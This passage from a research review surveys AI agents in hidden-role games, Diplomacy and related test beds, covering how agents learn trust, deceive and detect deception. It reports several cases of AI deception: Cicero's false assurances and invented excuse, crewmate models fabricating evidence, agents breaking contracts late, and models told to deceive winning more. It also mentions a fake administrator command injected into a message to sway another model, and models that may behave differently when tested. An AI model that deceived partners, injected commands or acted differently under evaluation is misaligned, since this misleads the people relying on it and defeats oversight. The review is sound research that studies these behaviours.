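The modified agent had two additions, both of which used information that is hidden from crewmates.

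- The critic received every player's true role and distance from the agent, which made its estimates less noisy.
- A small extra network tried to predict the roles from the agent's memory, and training adjusted the memory to make these predictions more accurate.

Both additions were used only during training. In the finished agent, the actor relied only on what a player could observe. Each kind of agent went through ten training runs of a billion steps.

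| How most games ended after training | Standard agent, runs | Modified agent, runs |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor wins by freezing | 10 | 5 |
| Crewmates win by vote | 0 | 3 |
| Crewmates win by delivering fuel | 0 | 2 |

If the additions made no difference, all five exceptions would fall in the same group of ten only about 3% of the time, so the difference is probably real. But the researchers tested the additions together, so they could not tell which one mattered. The outcomes varied partly because the researchers had chosen the game's settings to elicit a wide range of strategies.

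Kopparapu and colleagues call the three patterns equilibria, meaning that learning settled there, not that they are Nash equilibria. Once one team wins quickly, the other gets too little useful feedback to discover a counter-strategy. In the runs that crewmates came to dominate, roles could be predicted well from their memory early in training. By the end, the predictions were about equally good in all three patterns, presumably because the impostors had also improved. The early difference does not prove that recognising the impostor caused the wins, since crewmates who survive longer also see more evidence.

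When crewmates won by delivering fuel, they tended to work in two pairs, and partners often voted alike. Human players of Among Us use the same buddy system. The evidence comes from only ten episodes. The researchers also ordered the data so that the two closest crewmates came first, which would make a close pair appear in any group. The matching votes are better evidence of trust, although partners who saw the same events might vote alike without trusting each other.

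In a sample episode, the players jailed an innocent crewmate before they jailed the impostor. The impostor attacked a crewmate and missed, and the others, apparently unable to tell attacker from target, jailed the target. The impostor then attacked a second crewmate and missed again. This crewmate voted to jail the impostor at almost every step, and eventually another joined in. Only four players were still active, so two votes were enough.

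The standard agent had the same rules and the same amount of practice, but its crewmates never prevailed. At this scale, rewards for winning, fuel and freezing were not enough to teach them whom to suspect. Training succeeded only when the simulator revealed the answers afterwards, and then only half the time. A designer can supply those answers in a game, but not for real partners whose motives nobody knows.

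### What the agents could remember

Both agents had a recurrent memory of 128 numbers. Training split each game into stretches of 100 steps. An error could change how the network stored an earlier observation only if both fell in the same stretch.

Votes, however, could be 200 steps apart. If a crewmate sees the impostor following someone at step 30 and votes at step 200, no training stretch contains both events. The network therefore cannot learn directly from the vote to store the sighting.

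The agents may still have remembered evidence for more than 100 steps. A recurrent network can carry information over more steps in play than it did in training, and a habit of storing suspicions that helps over 50 steps may also help over 170. The critic's estimates can also carry information about later rewards back across the 100-step boundary. The modified agent had another reason to retain evidence, because it had to predict roles even when no vote was near. The strongest evidence, a witnessed attack, requires almost no memory because it starts a vote immediately.

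The 100-step limit alone cannot explain why the standard agent did worse, because both agents had it. Kopparapu and colleagues report no runs with longer stretches, so it is unknown whether they would have helped. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) used the same length for baseline agents across more than 50 environments, including Hidden Agenda.

### Fixed roles and familiar partners

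Each network always played the same role with the same four others. The players' colours changed from game to game, so a crewmate could not learn to suspect a particular colour. But it could learn the habits of its one impostor and three fellow crewmates, which is a different skill from judging a stranger.

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models as crewmates in a version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stayed silent in discussions and voted out whoever spoke, who was always the impostor. In other cases, they waited in the starting room and suspected anyone who left. These conventions won nearly every game at first, but would fail against an impostor who knew them or alongside a crewmate who did not. The researchers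 solved the problem by keeping one crewmate from learning.

Agapiou and colleagues instead test agents with unfamiliar players in three Hidden Agenda scenarios. In the first, trained crewmates face an unfamiliar impostor. In the second, a trained impostor faces unfamiliar crewmates. In the third, two trained crewmates and two unfamiliar ones face an unfamiliar impostor. But the unfamiliar impostors attack at the first opportunity, and the crewmates who face the trained impostor are not very good at detecting it. An agent could therefore do well in all three scenarios without ever meeting a partner who earns its trust before attacking.

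### Putting language back

Language models can discuss their suspicions, but those that Sarkar and colleagues trained had the same difficulty as the standard agent. Training a small model (1.5 billion parameters) with rewards for winning and completing tasks raised its win rate, but the model voted for every player with equal probability. This happened even when training started from a version that could identify the impostor.

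They then added two training signals based on the impostor's true identity. One trained each crewmate to predict the impostor after every message. The other rewarded a speaker for raising the total probability that the living crewmates assigned to the true impostor. Suppose three crewmates assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a message changes these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The total rises from 0.9 to 1.3, so the speaker receives a reward of 0.4.

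With both signals, crewmates won twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of the improvement came from learning to predict the impostor. Against impostors that kept adapting, they won 51–56% of games. But the speaking reward depends on how persuasive a message is, whether or not it is true. Crewmates often invented evidence against the right suspect, deceiving their teammates even though the conclusion was correct.

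Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and GLM-4, though much stronger models now exist. Training on wins alone gave erratic results across six games. In Werewolf, the average reward, which ranges from 0 to 1, peaked at about 0.88 and ended near 0.38. Avalon's Assassin, who can win at the end by naming Merlin, was an exception and improved steadily. Its reward depends heavily on one guess, which makes credit assignment easier.

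The researchers then rewarded models for identifying roles correctly and for messages that moved the group's decisions as intended. The win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, and from near zero to 65–75% in Avalon. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained model played 100 games against each of nine opponents, winning 72% against Kimi-K2.5, 96% against Qwen3-4B and between 72% and 96% against the others.

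This is better evidence of a transferable skill than the Hidden Agenda runs provide. But the trained model controlled every player on the good side, so the test did not show whether it could cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. Raters who reviewed complete games gave it an average of 2.52 out of 5 for overall value, compared with 1.43 for the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues describe the raters as human, but one of their checks treats Qwen3.7-Plus as an evaluator, so some of the ratings may have come from an AI model.

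### Deceiving and detecting

Other researchers test language models without training them further. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 810 text-only games, each with five crewmates and two impostors, using 11 older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They gave each model separate chess-style ratings as an impostor and as a crewmate. Models trained to reason at length were much better impostors than the others, but not clearly better crewmates. In a later version with 18 models, they again found that models trained with reinforcement learning were comparatively better at deceiving than at detecting deception. *The Traitors* reports a similar imbalance in GPT-4o, also an older model, but with only ten runs per model.

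The design may explain part of the gap. A model fills one of five crewmate seats but one of two impostor seats, so its skill affects the result less when it plays as a crewmate.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this more carefully by estimating each model's contribution in each role. It ran 31,472 eight-player games of Werewolf, each with two werewolves. The models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were leading ones as of February 2026, but stronger ones have appeared since. The two best, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, helped their side both as werewolves and as villagers, so skill at deception need not exceed skill at detection. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast hurt their side when they played the seer, who secretly learns other players' roles and has to share this knowledge without attracting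 suspicion.

Each prompt contained everything the model had observed so far, with the oldest part removed only if the text grew too long. The models therefore had to interpret the history but, unlike the agents in Hidden Agenda, did not have to learn what to store.

Two further tests examine the skills behind the wins. In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu had nine models play 90,720 games in which three players share a secret word and a fourth, the impostor, has a related one. The impostor's win rate ranged from 27.8% to 69.0%. Models that detected impostors more accurately tended to do better overall, but the correlation was not statistically significant. *Beyond Survival* (2025) compares models' statements and votes in Werewolf with the strategies of the winning side. About half of the models scored below 0.50. This method can penalize a good move that the winners did not make.

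### Deception without words

Almost all such environments are text-only, according to *QUACK* (2026), so they leave out most of the physical behaviour that suspicion in Hidden Agenda is based on. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) included such behaviour in a three-dimensional version of Among Us built in Minecraft, with six crewmates and two impostors.

At first, impostors saw only what was in front of them, and they made no kills in ten games, five with GPT-4.1-mini and five with Qwen3.6-27B. Crewmates with the same restriction also failed. The researchers therefore gave both sides a full map with the other players' last known positions. In Hidden Agenda, agents received privileged information only during training, but here the models used it while playing. The later results therefore provide little evidence about whether the models could track a suspect by sight.

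Ahn and colleagues distinguished 23 kinds of deceptive act, from pretending to do a task to inventing an alibi. Winning impostor models differed from losing ones more clearly in their imitation of an ordinary crewmate's behaviour than in anything they said, although some of the best models relied mainly on false statements. Outright lies may be less common than evasion even in a purely verbal game. In the text version of Among Us used in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers. A detector that checks only whether statements are true would miss both evasion and imitation.

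## Diplomacy and other games of breakable alliances

In hidden-role games, the rules assign players to sides, and the players have to work out who is on which side. In the board game Diplomacy, which has no secret roles, players choose their own allies and can turn on them at any time.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. The standard map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres that each support one army or fleet (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019, *No Press Diplomacy*). A player wins by controlling 18 centres, and players can also agree to a draw. A turn has three steps.

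1. Players negotiate in private and may promise anything.
2. Each player secretly writes an order for every unit it controls.
3. All the orders become public and take effect at the same moment.

In Diplomacy, all units are equally strong, only one fits in a province, and there are no dice, so an attack usually needs support from another unit. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. If France orders its army in Paris into Burgundy and Germany orders its army in Munich there too, neither gets in. If France's army in Marseilles supports the move, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. Germany can keep France out only with Italy's help, because an Italian attack on Marseilles from Piedmont would cut off the support and leave France and Germany tied again.

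Suppose Italy promises Germany that it will attack France. Germany must decide whether to trust Italy, because if Italy doesn't attack, a French army ends up next to Munich. Italy has a reason to deceive Germany if France has offered it something better. Even if Italy is sincere, it has a commitment problem, since nobody sees its orders until they take effect and the rules don't penalise a broken promise.

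Only one of the seven players in Diplomacy can win, so the seven have no joint gain to share. But any two can gain at the expense of the other five, which gives each pair mixed motives. Cooperation in Diplomacy therefore always harms other players, unlike cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Anthony and colleagues estimate that the players have between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal joint actions per turn, compared with fewer than 100 legal moves in chess. Paquette and colleagues put the average number of possible orders for a unit at 26, so 34 units would have roughly 26³⁴, or 10⁴⁸, combinations, which is within that range. These numbers cover only orders, not messages.

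### Versions without messages

The first learning agents for Diplomacy played the "no-press" version, in which players cannot send messages. Paquette and colleagues chose this version so that an agent could learn how the game works before it had to learn to communicate. They trained their agent, DipNet, on more than 150,000 human games to predict players' orders. It predicted 61% of individual orders correctly when it was given the correct orders for the preceding units, but it predicted a player's complete set of orders correctly only 23.5% of the time. It still beat the older programs, which followed hand-written rules.

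Players who cannot send messages can still signal through their orders. In one example from the paper, Russia orders its army in St Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London. The order is impossible and has no effect on the board, but it may suggest to France that it should attack England. DipNet therefore took the previous orders as an input, encoded to show who had helped or attacked whom. The last round of moves was enough to infer the current relationships, so the agent needed little memory of other players' conduct.

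Further training by self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself, barely improved DipNet. Anthony and colleagues made reinforcement learning work by having their agent consider only a small sample of promising orders for itself and another sample of what the other players might do. For each combination, the agent works out the position after one turn and estimates its chances from there with a neural network. It then picks the orders with the best average estimate. The resulting agents clearly beat DipNet but remained fairly easy to exploit.

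Self-play has a further weakness in games with allies. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier agent that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game. It did poorly in games with several human players because it had not learned what human allies expect. Meta kept self-play close to human play when training its next no-press agent, Diplodocus, but the agent still broke some conventions. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Zijlstra recalls a game in which Diplodocus entered an Austrian home centre early on, which players would often regard as an act of war.

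### Adding formal agreements

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, extended the agents of Anthony and colleagues so that they could make contracts in a simple formal language. A contract limits what each of two players may order on the coming turn. The researchers tried two ways for agents to agree on one.

- **Mutual Proposal** allows only a peace contract. Neither player may attack the other's units, enter or hold the other's supply centres, or help anyone else to do so. The contract applies if both players propose it.
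- **Propose-Choose** allows contracts that specify every order both sides will give. Each agent may propose one contract to each other player, and then picks one of those it has made or received. A contract applies only if both sides pick it, so an agent that asks for too much will probably lose its partner to a better offer.

To judge a contract, an agent simulates the next turn many times with the contract in force and compares the results with what it expects without a deal. It looks for a contract close to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose Red and Green each have a 14% chance of winning without a deal. One contract would raise these to 20% and 15%, and another would raise both to 17%. The products of the gains are 6 × 1 = 6 and 3 × 3 = 9, so the second contract is better by this standard, although its total gain is smaller.

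At first, the agents had to keep their contracts. Agents that could negotiate won more often than agents that could not, up to 2.49 times as often with the Propose-Choose protocol and up to 56% more often with Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with the number of agents that could negotiate, since each had more possible partners.

### Breaking contracts and punishing breaches

Kramár and colleagues then made the contracts non-binding, as agreements are in the real game. They compared several kinds of agent.

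| Agent | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps every contract | Beats agents that cannot negotiate |
| Simple Deviator | Agrees to contracts, then plays as if it had not | Beats Baseline Negotiators |
| Conditional Deviator | Picks its best orders on the assumption that its partner will keep the contract | Wins two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators |
| Binary Negotiator | Makes no more deals with an agent that has broken one with it | Greatly reduces the Conditional Deviator's advantage, or reverses it |
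| Sanctioning Agent | Tries to reduce the chances of an agent that has broken a contract with it | Wins more often than Conditional Deviators when Sanctioning Agents are the majority |

Both defensive agents react to a single breach for the rest of the game, much as grim trigger does in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They need to remember only one bit about each partner, and they don't have to judge whether a promise was broken, because a program can compare the orders with the contract.

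A Sanctioning Agent picks the action that maximizes its own chance of winning minus the offender's. Suppose one action gives each of them a 20% chance, while another gives the agent 17% and the offender 10%. The differences are 0 and 7 points, so the agent chooses the second action, lowering its own chance by 3 points to lower the offender's by 10.

Conditional Deviators are easy to punish because they break contracts for even a slight gain, often early in the game. The researchers therefore designed a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. They tuned both thresholds for play against six Sanctioning Agents.

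The best version of the Learned Deviator won only 1.7% more often than a Sanctioning Agent with Mutual Proposal and 1.0% more often with Propose-Choose. If every game has one winner, the larger figure means a winning chance of about 14.5% instead of 14.25%. The Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its contracts with Mutual Proposal and 99.7% with Propose-Choose. It broke the rest late, on average on turn 82 of games that lasted 101 turns, or turn 93 of 110. It won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, but this doesn't show how much the breach helped, because the agent waited until its rivals were already weak.

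Sanctions therefore removed nearly all the advantage of breaking contracts, but they didn't make agents inherently trustworthy. The Learned Deviator kept its contracts because breaking them seldom helped it. Kramár and colleagues note that human players sometimes follow the same strategy and save their betrayal for a decisive moment late in the game.

The defence is also not fully stable. Punishing hurts the punisher too, so an agent that learns may stop doing it, and Sanctioning Agents may be tempted to break contracts. The researchers describe a population of them as only near an equilibrium. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation can be fully stable because there may always be another round, whereas a Diplomacy player close to victory has little to fear from later retaliation. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, on DeepMind's website, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) suggest repeated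 games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, as possible remedies.

The experiment did not test whether agents would learn to punish, because the researchers programmed the punishment. They kept the neural networks fixed and adjusted only the Learned Deviator's two thresholds.

### How Cicero negotiated in English

Cicero, which Meta also presented in 2022, negotiated with people in ordinary English. Bakhtin and colleagues entered it anonymously in 40 games of an online league, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It averaged 25.8% of the available points, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

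Cicero separates planning from talking. A planning program chooses its orders, and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on human games, writes the messages. "Intents" link the two. These are the actions Cicero plans to take and the actions it would like its partner to take. If Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria with Italy's support, for example, the language model might ask Italy for that support. Cicero recalculates the intents whenever it sends or receives a message, and finally plays its latest plan.

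The planning program also determines how far to rely on other players' promises. It estimates how a human would act after the same conversation, then adjusts that estimate for what the player stands to gain, without classifying messages as true or false. In the simplest case, with everyone else's actions held fixed, it multiplies the estimated probability of each action by e^(v/λ), where v is the action's value to that player, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger λ keeps the prediction closer to the estimate of human behavior.

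Suppose humans who promise support attack instead 10% of the time. If attacking would be worth 0.1 more to the ally than keeping the promise, and λ is 0.05, the weight of the attack is multiplied by e², or about 7.4. The odds of an attack become 0.74 to 0.9, so Cicero assigns it a probability of 45%. If the ally would gain nothing by attacking, the probability stays at 10%. Cicero's trust in an ally is therefore a prediction based on both their conversation and what the ally would gain by breaking the promise.

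In one example, Cicero plays France and has offered England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England's fleet will withdraw, and withdraws its own. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and attacks first. If England agrees but also asks Cicero to leave two provinces, Cicero rejects that request as too dangerous.

### Was Cicero honest?

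Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They based its messages about the current turn on the orders it planned to give. To label human messages with intents, they used a program trained on conversations that seemed truthful. But a filter removed messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, such as those that revealed an attack to its victim. Cicero could therefore withhold information, and it could also change its plan after making a promise.

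Park and colleagues searched the published transcripts and found conduct that contradicts the description. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Elsewhere, it agreed with England on a demilitarised zone and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

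Cicero's design suggests how this could happen. Its planning program chose intents only for the current turn. A model that imitated humans produced those for later turns, so a promise about the future might not match any plan. The intents covered only moves on the board, so they could not prevent a false excuse for an absence. Some false statements were probably errors. Experts rated unfiltered messages from 126 situations and found that about 7% did not fit Cicero's plan. In a separate test, a filter meant to catch such messages detected only 65% of them.

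Whatever the cause, England received a false assurance in the first example and suffered for it. But Park and colleagues present selected examples and do not count how many promises Cicero kept. They attribute to one of Cicero's developers the strong claim that it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. The transcripts disprove that claim, but they do not show that Cicero was less honest than the people it played.

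*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 games of Diplomacy in which humans took two to four seats and copies of Cicero took the rest. The humans knew they were playing with a bot. They entered their planned moves before each round of negotiation and marked the messages they sent or received as lies or truths. A program translated the messages into moves and compared those moves with the final orders.

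| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Success rate of attempts to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By this count, Cicero broke commitments less often than people did, but the count is rough. In a manual check, only 51% of the broken commitments that the detection program reported were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It also could not detect the betrayal of a general alliance, which involves no specific move. The percentages are shares of all messages, most of which contain no promise, so they do not show what fraction of its promises each side broke.

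People nevertheless suspected Cicero more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other humans. They also lied to it more. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 273 deliberate lies to Cicero and 45 to humans, or 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages that humans sent. But humans sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to one another. Lies made up about 5% of their messages to Cicero and about 2% of their messages to humans, a smaller but still clear gap. The researchers favour the explanation that people expected Cicero not to hold grudges. This would fit its design, since Cicero did not consider how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

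### Strategy rather than cooperation

Cicero won 20 of these 24 games. To find out how much its messages contributed, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran another 180 games in which all seven players were copies of Cicero. In each game, only three copies could send messages. Depending on the game, those three used full English, messages about moves only, or random messages from old games.

The best of these conditions, messages about moves only, gained a player 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did. The 95% interval ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so the true effect may be zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centres. Cicero's messages therefore made little difference when it played with copies of itself. They may matter more with human partners, who respond differently, but Cicero persuaded humans only half as often as other humans did. Together with its win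 rate, this is good evidence that Cicero won mainly through better moves.

A win in Diplomacy is weak evidence of skill at trust or commitment, because a player who plans well enough can win with mediocre diplomacy, at least in short games with ten minutes or less per turn. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) likewise criticises much of the work on language models for emphasising game outcomes over the negotiations.

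### Detecting offers that are too good to be true

*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Cicero's estimates of each player's prospects to detect deceptive proposals. Suppose Austria asks Italy for support and promises something in return. The paper's method, CTRL-D, calculates three quantities.

- **Bait** is what Italy would gain by following the proposal if Austria kept its promise.
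- **Switch** is what Italy would lose if it followed the proposal and Austria broke its promise.
- **Edge** is what Austria would gain if Italy followed the proposal while Austria carried out its own plan.

For example, suppose Italy's prospects are 0.16 if it sticks to its own plan and Austria does as promised, 0.20 if both follow the proposal, and 0.08 if Italy follows it and Austria cheats. The bait is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04 and the switch is 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12. If Austria's prospects when it cheats are 0.22 if Italy follows the proposal and 0.15 if Italy does not, the edge is 0.22 − 0.15 = 0.07. A small neural network uses these values and the wording of the message to predict whether the message is a lie.

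The researchers tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of them correctly, which is a precision of 95%, but it caught only 24% of the lies. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 55% of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of those it flagged were lies. If messages had been flagged at random, 8% of them would have been lies. Llama 3.1 8B was a small model even then, so its result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

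CTRL-D missed 61 lies, 41 of which contained no explicit proposal for a move. The method can't assess a false excuse or a feigned friendship. Its one false alarm was a sincere German offer to Russia, although Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia. The three values measure how tempting deception would be, not whether the sender intends it, so an honest player under strong temptation can look like a liar.

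In a larger set of games that included Cicero, reviewers compared the promises CTRL-D flagged with the orders that followed, and 73% of its alarms were correct. The researchers did not test whether such warnings help people during a game. The method also needs a program that can evaluate positions reliably, which exists for Diplomacy but not for most real negotiations.

### Language models without special training

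The agents described so far all learned from Diplomacy games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets ordinary language models play the full game without such training. The main obstacle was that a language model has to understand the board from text.

The system describes each unit's surroundings in words. For an Italian army in Venice, the description includes the neighbouring territories and who controls them, the presence of an Austrian fleet in Trieste, and the shortest path to the nearest enemies and supply centres. The prompt also lists all legal orders, recent orders and their results, the model's private diary, and its relationship with every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. Even so, the game engine rejected 6–14% of the models' orders as invalid.

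With this help, a model with 24 billion parameters could finish a game for about $1. In the standard test, the model being tested plays France in 20 games against six copies of the small model Devstral-Small, with three rounds of negotiation per turn. Testing one model for all 20 games cost between $15 for Mistral-Small and $250 for OpenAI's o3. To save more, the researchers could replay a single important turn many times, which used about one-eightieth as much text as playing whole games.

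The models included o3, Kimi-K2, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have stronger successors. Larger models generally scored higher, and o3 and Kimi-K2 did best. These two scored about the same when players could send messages, but o3 was clearly better when they couldn't. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relationships may have held o3 back, because it tended not to take territory from its allies. If so, keeping promises was a disadvantage in this test.

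### Which promises the models broke

Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises made by four models, over eight games for each model. One instance of GPT-4o identified the promises in a model's messages, and another judged whether the model's next orders kept them. The table shows the percentage of promises that each model broke.

| Type of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 | Kimi-K2 |
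|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 10.4 | 23.2 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Defence (such as non-aggression) | 18.9 | 28.7 | 34.1 | 49.3 |
| Joint attack | 59.8 | 78.1 | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| Support for a unit | 65.8 | 76.0 | 74.4 | 71.8 |

Overall, the rates of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. Kimi-K2 promised joint attacks much more often, and such promises are hard to keep, but that explains little of the difference. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48%.

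Duffy and colleagues think that the models understood the strategic cost of their promises and broke those that limited them most. A simpler possible explanation is that a model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires one exact order that matches the partner's move. Failing to act counted as a breach, so the figures include clumsy or invalid orders as well as betrayals. They therefore show how unreliable the models were as allies, but not how often they deceived.

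The use of GPT-4o as the judge adds more uncertainty. When it judged 50 messages at different randomness settings, its judgments matched 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. This check did not measure whether the judgments were correct. The rates also cannot be compared with the 0.76% figure for Cicero, because they are shares of promises and Cicero's figure is a share of messages.

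In a separate experiment, the researchers set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey how to win them over. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Lies improved the relationship in 11% of attempts, and a fake administrator command inserted into the message did so in 31%. The command exploits a weakness of language models rather than persuading the player, and a human opponent would probably have found it odd.

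### Cooperate to Compete: a simpler board with secret aims

Success in Diplomacy depends mostly on planning ability, so *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that demands less of it. Four players fight over 12 territories, under rules based on the board game Risk. Ten of the territories form four regions, and the other two control the routes between diagonally opposite regions. Each player has a secret goal of conquering two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to succeed wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border.

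On its turn, a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages. Deals are not binding. A player can also place up to two troops per turn on an opponent's territory, which gives the opponent immediate help rather than a promise. Because objectives are secret, players can mislead each other about them, which they can't do in Diplomacy, where everyone has the same objective. In one game, the Yellow player hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied with Blue, and then betrayed it to win.

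Forty people from the researchers' university played 82 games, each against three language models. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with only models playing. The six models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 Mini and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

| | Humans | Average of the six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
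|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with a deceptive message | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

The paper's introduction gives the humans' deal rate as 73.5% instead of 83.5%, but both figures are below the models' rate. People bargained harder and rarely promised troops to an opponent.

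The abstract describes humans as significantly less reliable partners than the models, but the results support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Humans kept 65.4% of their agreements and the average model kept 70.2%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the most agreements but, judging by its private reasoning, also deceived more often than the average model. A partner can evidently keep its deals and still mislead others, for example about its aims, so the share of agreements it keeps doesn't measure its honesty.

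O'Neill and colleagues then changed one player's instructions and left its three opponents as they were. They used 162 starting positions, on which the unchanged models won 22.2% of games.

| Change | Games won | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | 12.3% | 0.013 |
| Negotiate with only one partner | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| Bargain more aggressively | 30.9% | 0.024 |
| Seek more troops from opponents | 30.9% | 0.041 |
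| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 |

Negotiation matters more here than it did among copies of Cicero, since a player who could not negotiate won only about half as often. Players limited to one partner kept more of their agreements (77.0% instead of 70.6%), which fits the idea that repeated dealings make partners more reliable.

The instruction to deceive produced the highest win rate. It raised the share of negotiations with a deceptive message from 21.1% to 83.0%, but the share of agreements kept fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%, so most of the added deception did not involve breaking deals. The evidence that the instruction helps is moderate. The improvement amounts to about 17 more wins in 162 games, and its p-value of 0.017 is just above the 0.0167 threshold set by a standard correction for testing three prompts meant to improve play.

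The gain also depends on the opponents' behavior staying the same. Each game has one winner, so if all four players received the same instruction, their average win rate would still be 25%. The opponents had no instruction to punish deceit and kept accepting nearly every deal. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that future versions could take troops from players who break agreements. Such a penalty would deter broken deals, as sanctions did in the experiments of Kramár and colleagues, but it would not punish lies about a player's secret objective.

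## What a score in a test bed shows

In Cooperate to Compete, the same model won more often when it was instructed to deceive. Its score therefore reflected its instructions, its opponents and the rules as well as the model. To know whether a model will be trustworthy elsewhere, researchers have to separate these influences. Cecilia Tilli argues from four premises that experiments with classic games cannot do this reliably. The argument appears in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, an essay from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field.

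- Simple games are easy to interpret, but their results may not carry over to complex settings. In complex games, it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning skill.
- Language models react to wording that has nothing to do with the incentives, and they probably know the classic games from their training data.
- Current models are not very strategic. A model may cooperate because it has not worked out how to gain by defecting, and observers may mistake this for safe behaviour.
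- Models may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

If she is right, cooperation in such games is weak evidence of cooperation in practice. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports some of these premises better than others.

### A longer game reverses the ranking

An informal study of the game So Long Sucker found that different models did well in a small game and a larger one, which suggests that the small game can't stand in for the larger. John Nash and three other game theorists designed So Long Sucker in 1950. Four players start with chips of their own colour and take turns placing them on piles. When a chip lands on another of the same colour, the player of that colour captures the pile. A player who runs out of chips must get some from another player or drop out, and the last player left wins. Players therefore need allies, but only one of them can win, so no alliance can last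 to the end.

*So Long Sucker*, a forum post from January 2026, reports 162 games among Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. Stronger models have since overtaken all four. The same developer later published different figures for the long games in *SLS-Bench v1*.

| Games won | 3 chips each, about 17 turns | 7 chips each, about 54 turns (first report) | 7 chips each (later report) |
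|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 10% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 90% | 70% |

In the later figures, Gemini won 4 of 43 short games and 7 of 10 long ones. Ten long games is a small sample, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the reversal. If Gemini's true win rate were the same at both lengths, an increase this large would occur only about once in 5,000 comparisons.

The cause is less clear. The post concludes that short tests hide a talent for deception, but long games also require more planning and a better understanding of the board. A reader who tried the game complained that Kimi K2 was repeatedly wrong about who held which chips, and the developer agreed. Such a model will lose long games even if nobody deceives it, which is the difficulty Tilli sees in complex games. *SLS-Bench v1* also acknowledges that the models did not all face the same opponents in the same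 configurations, and calls its rankings "not rigorous".

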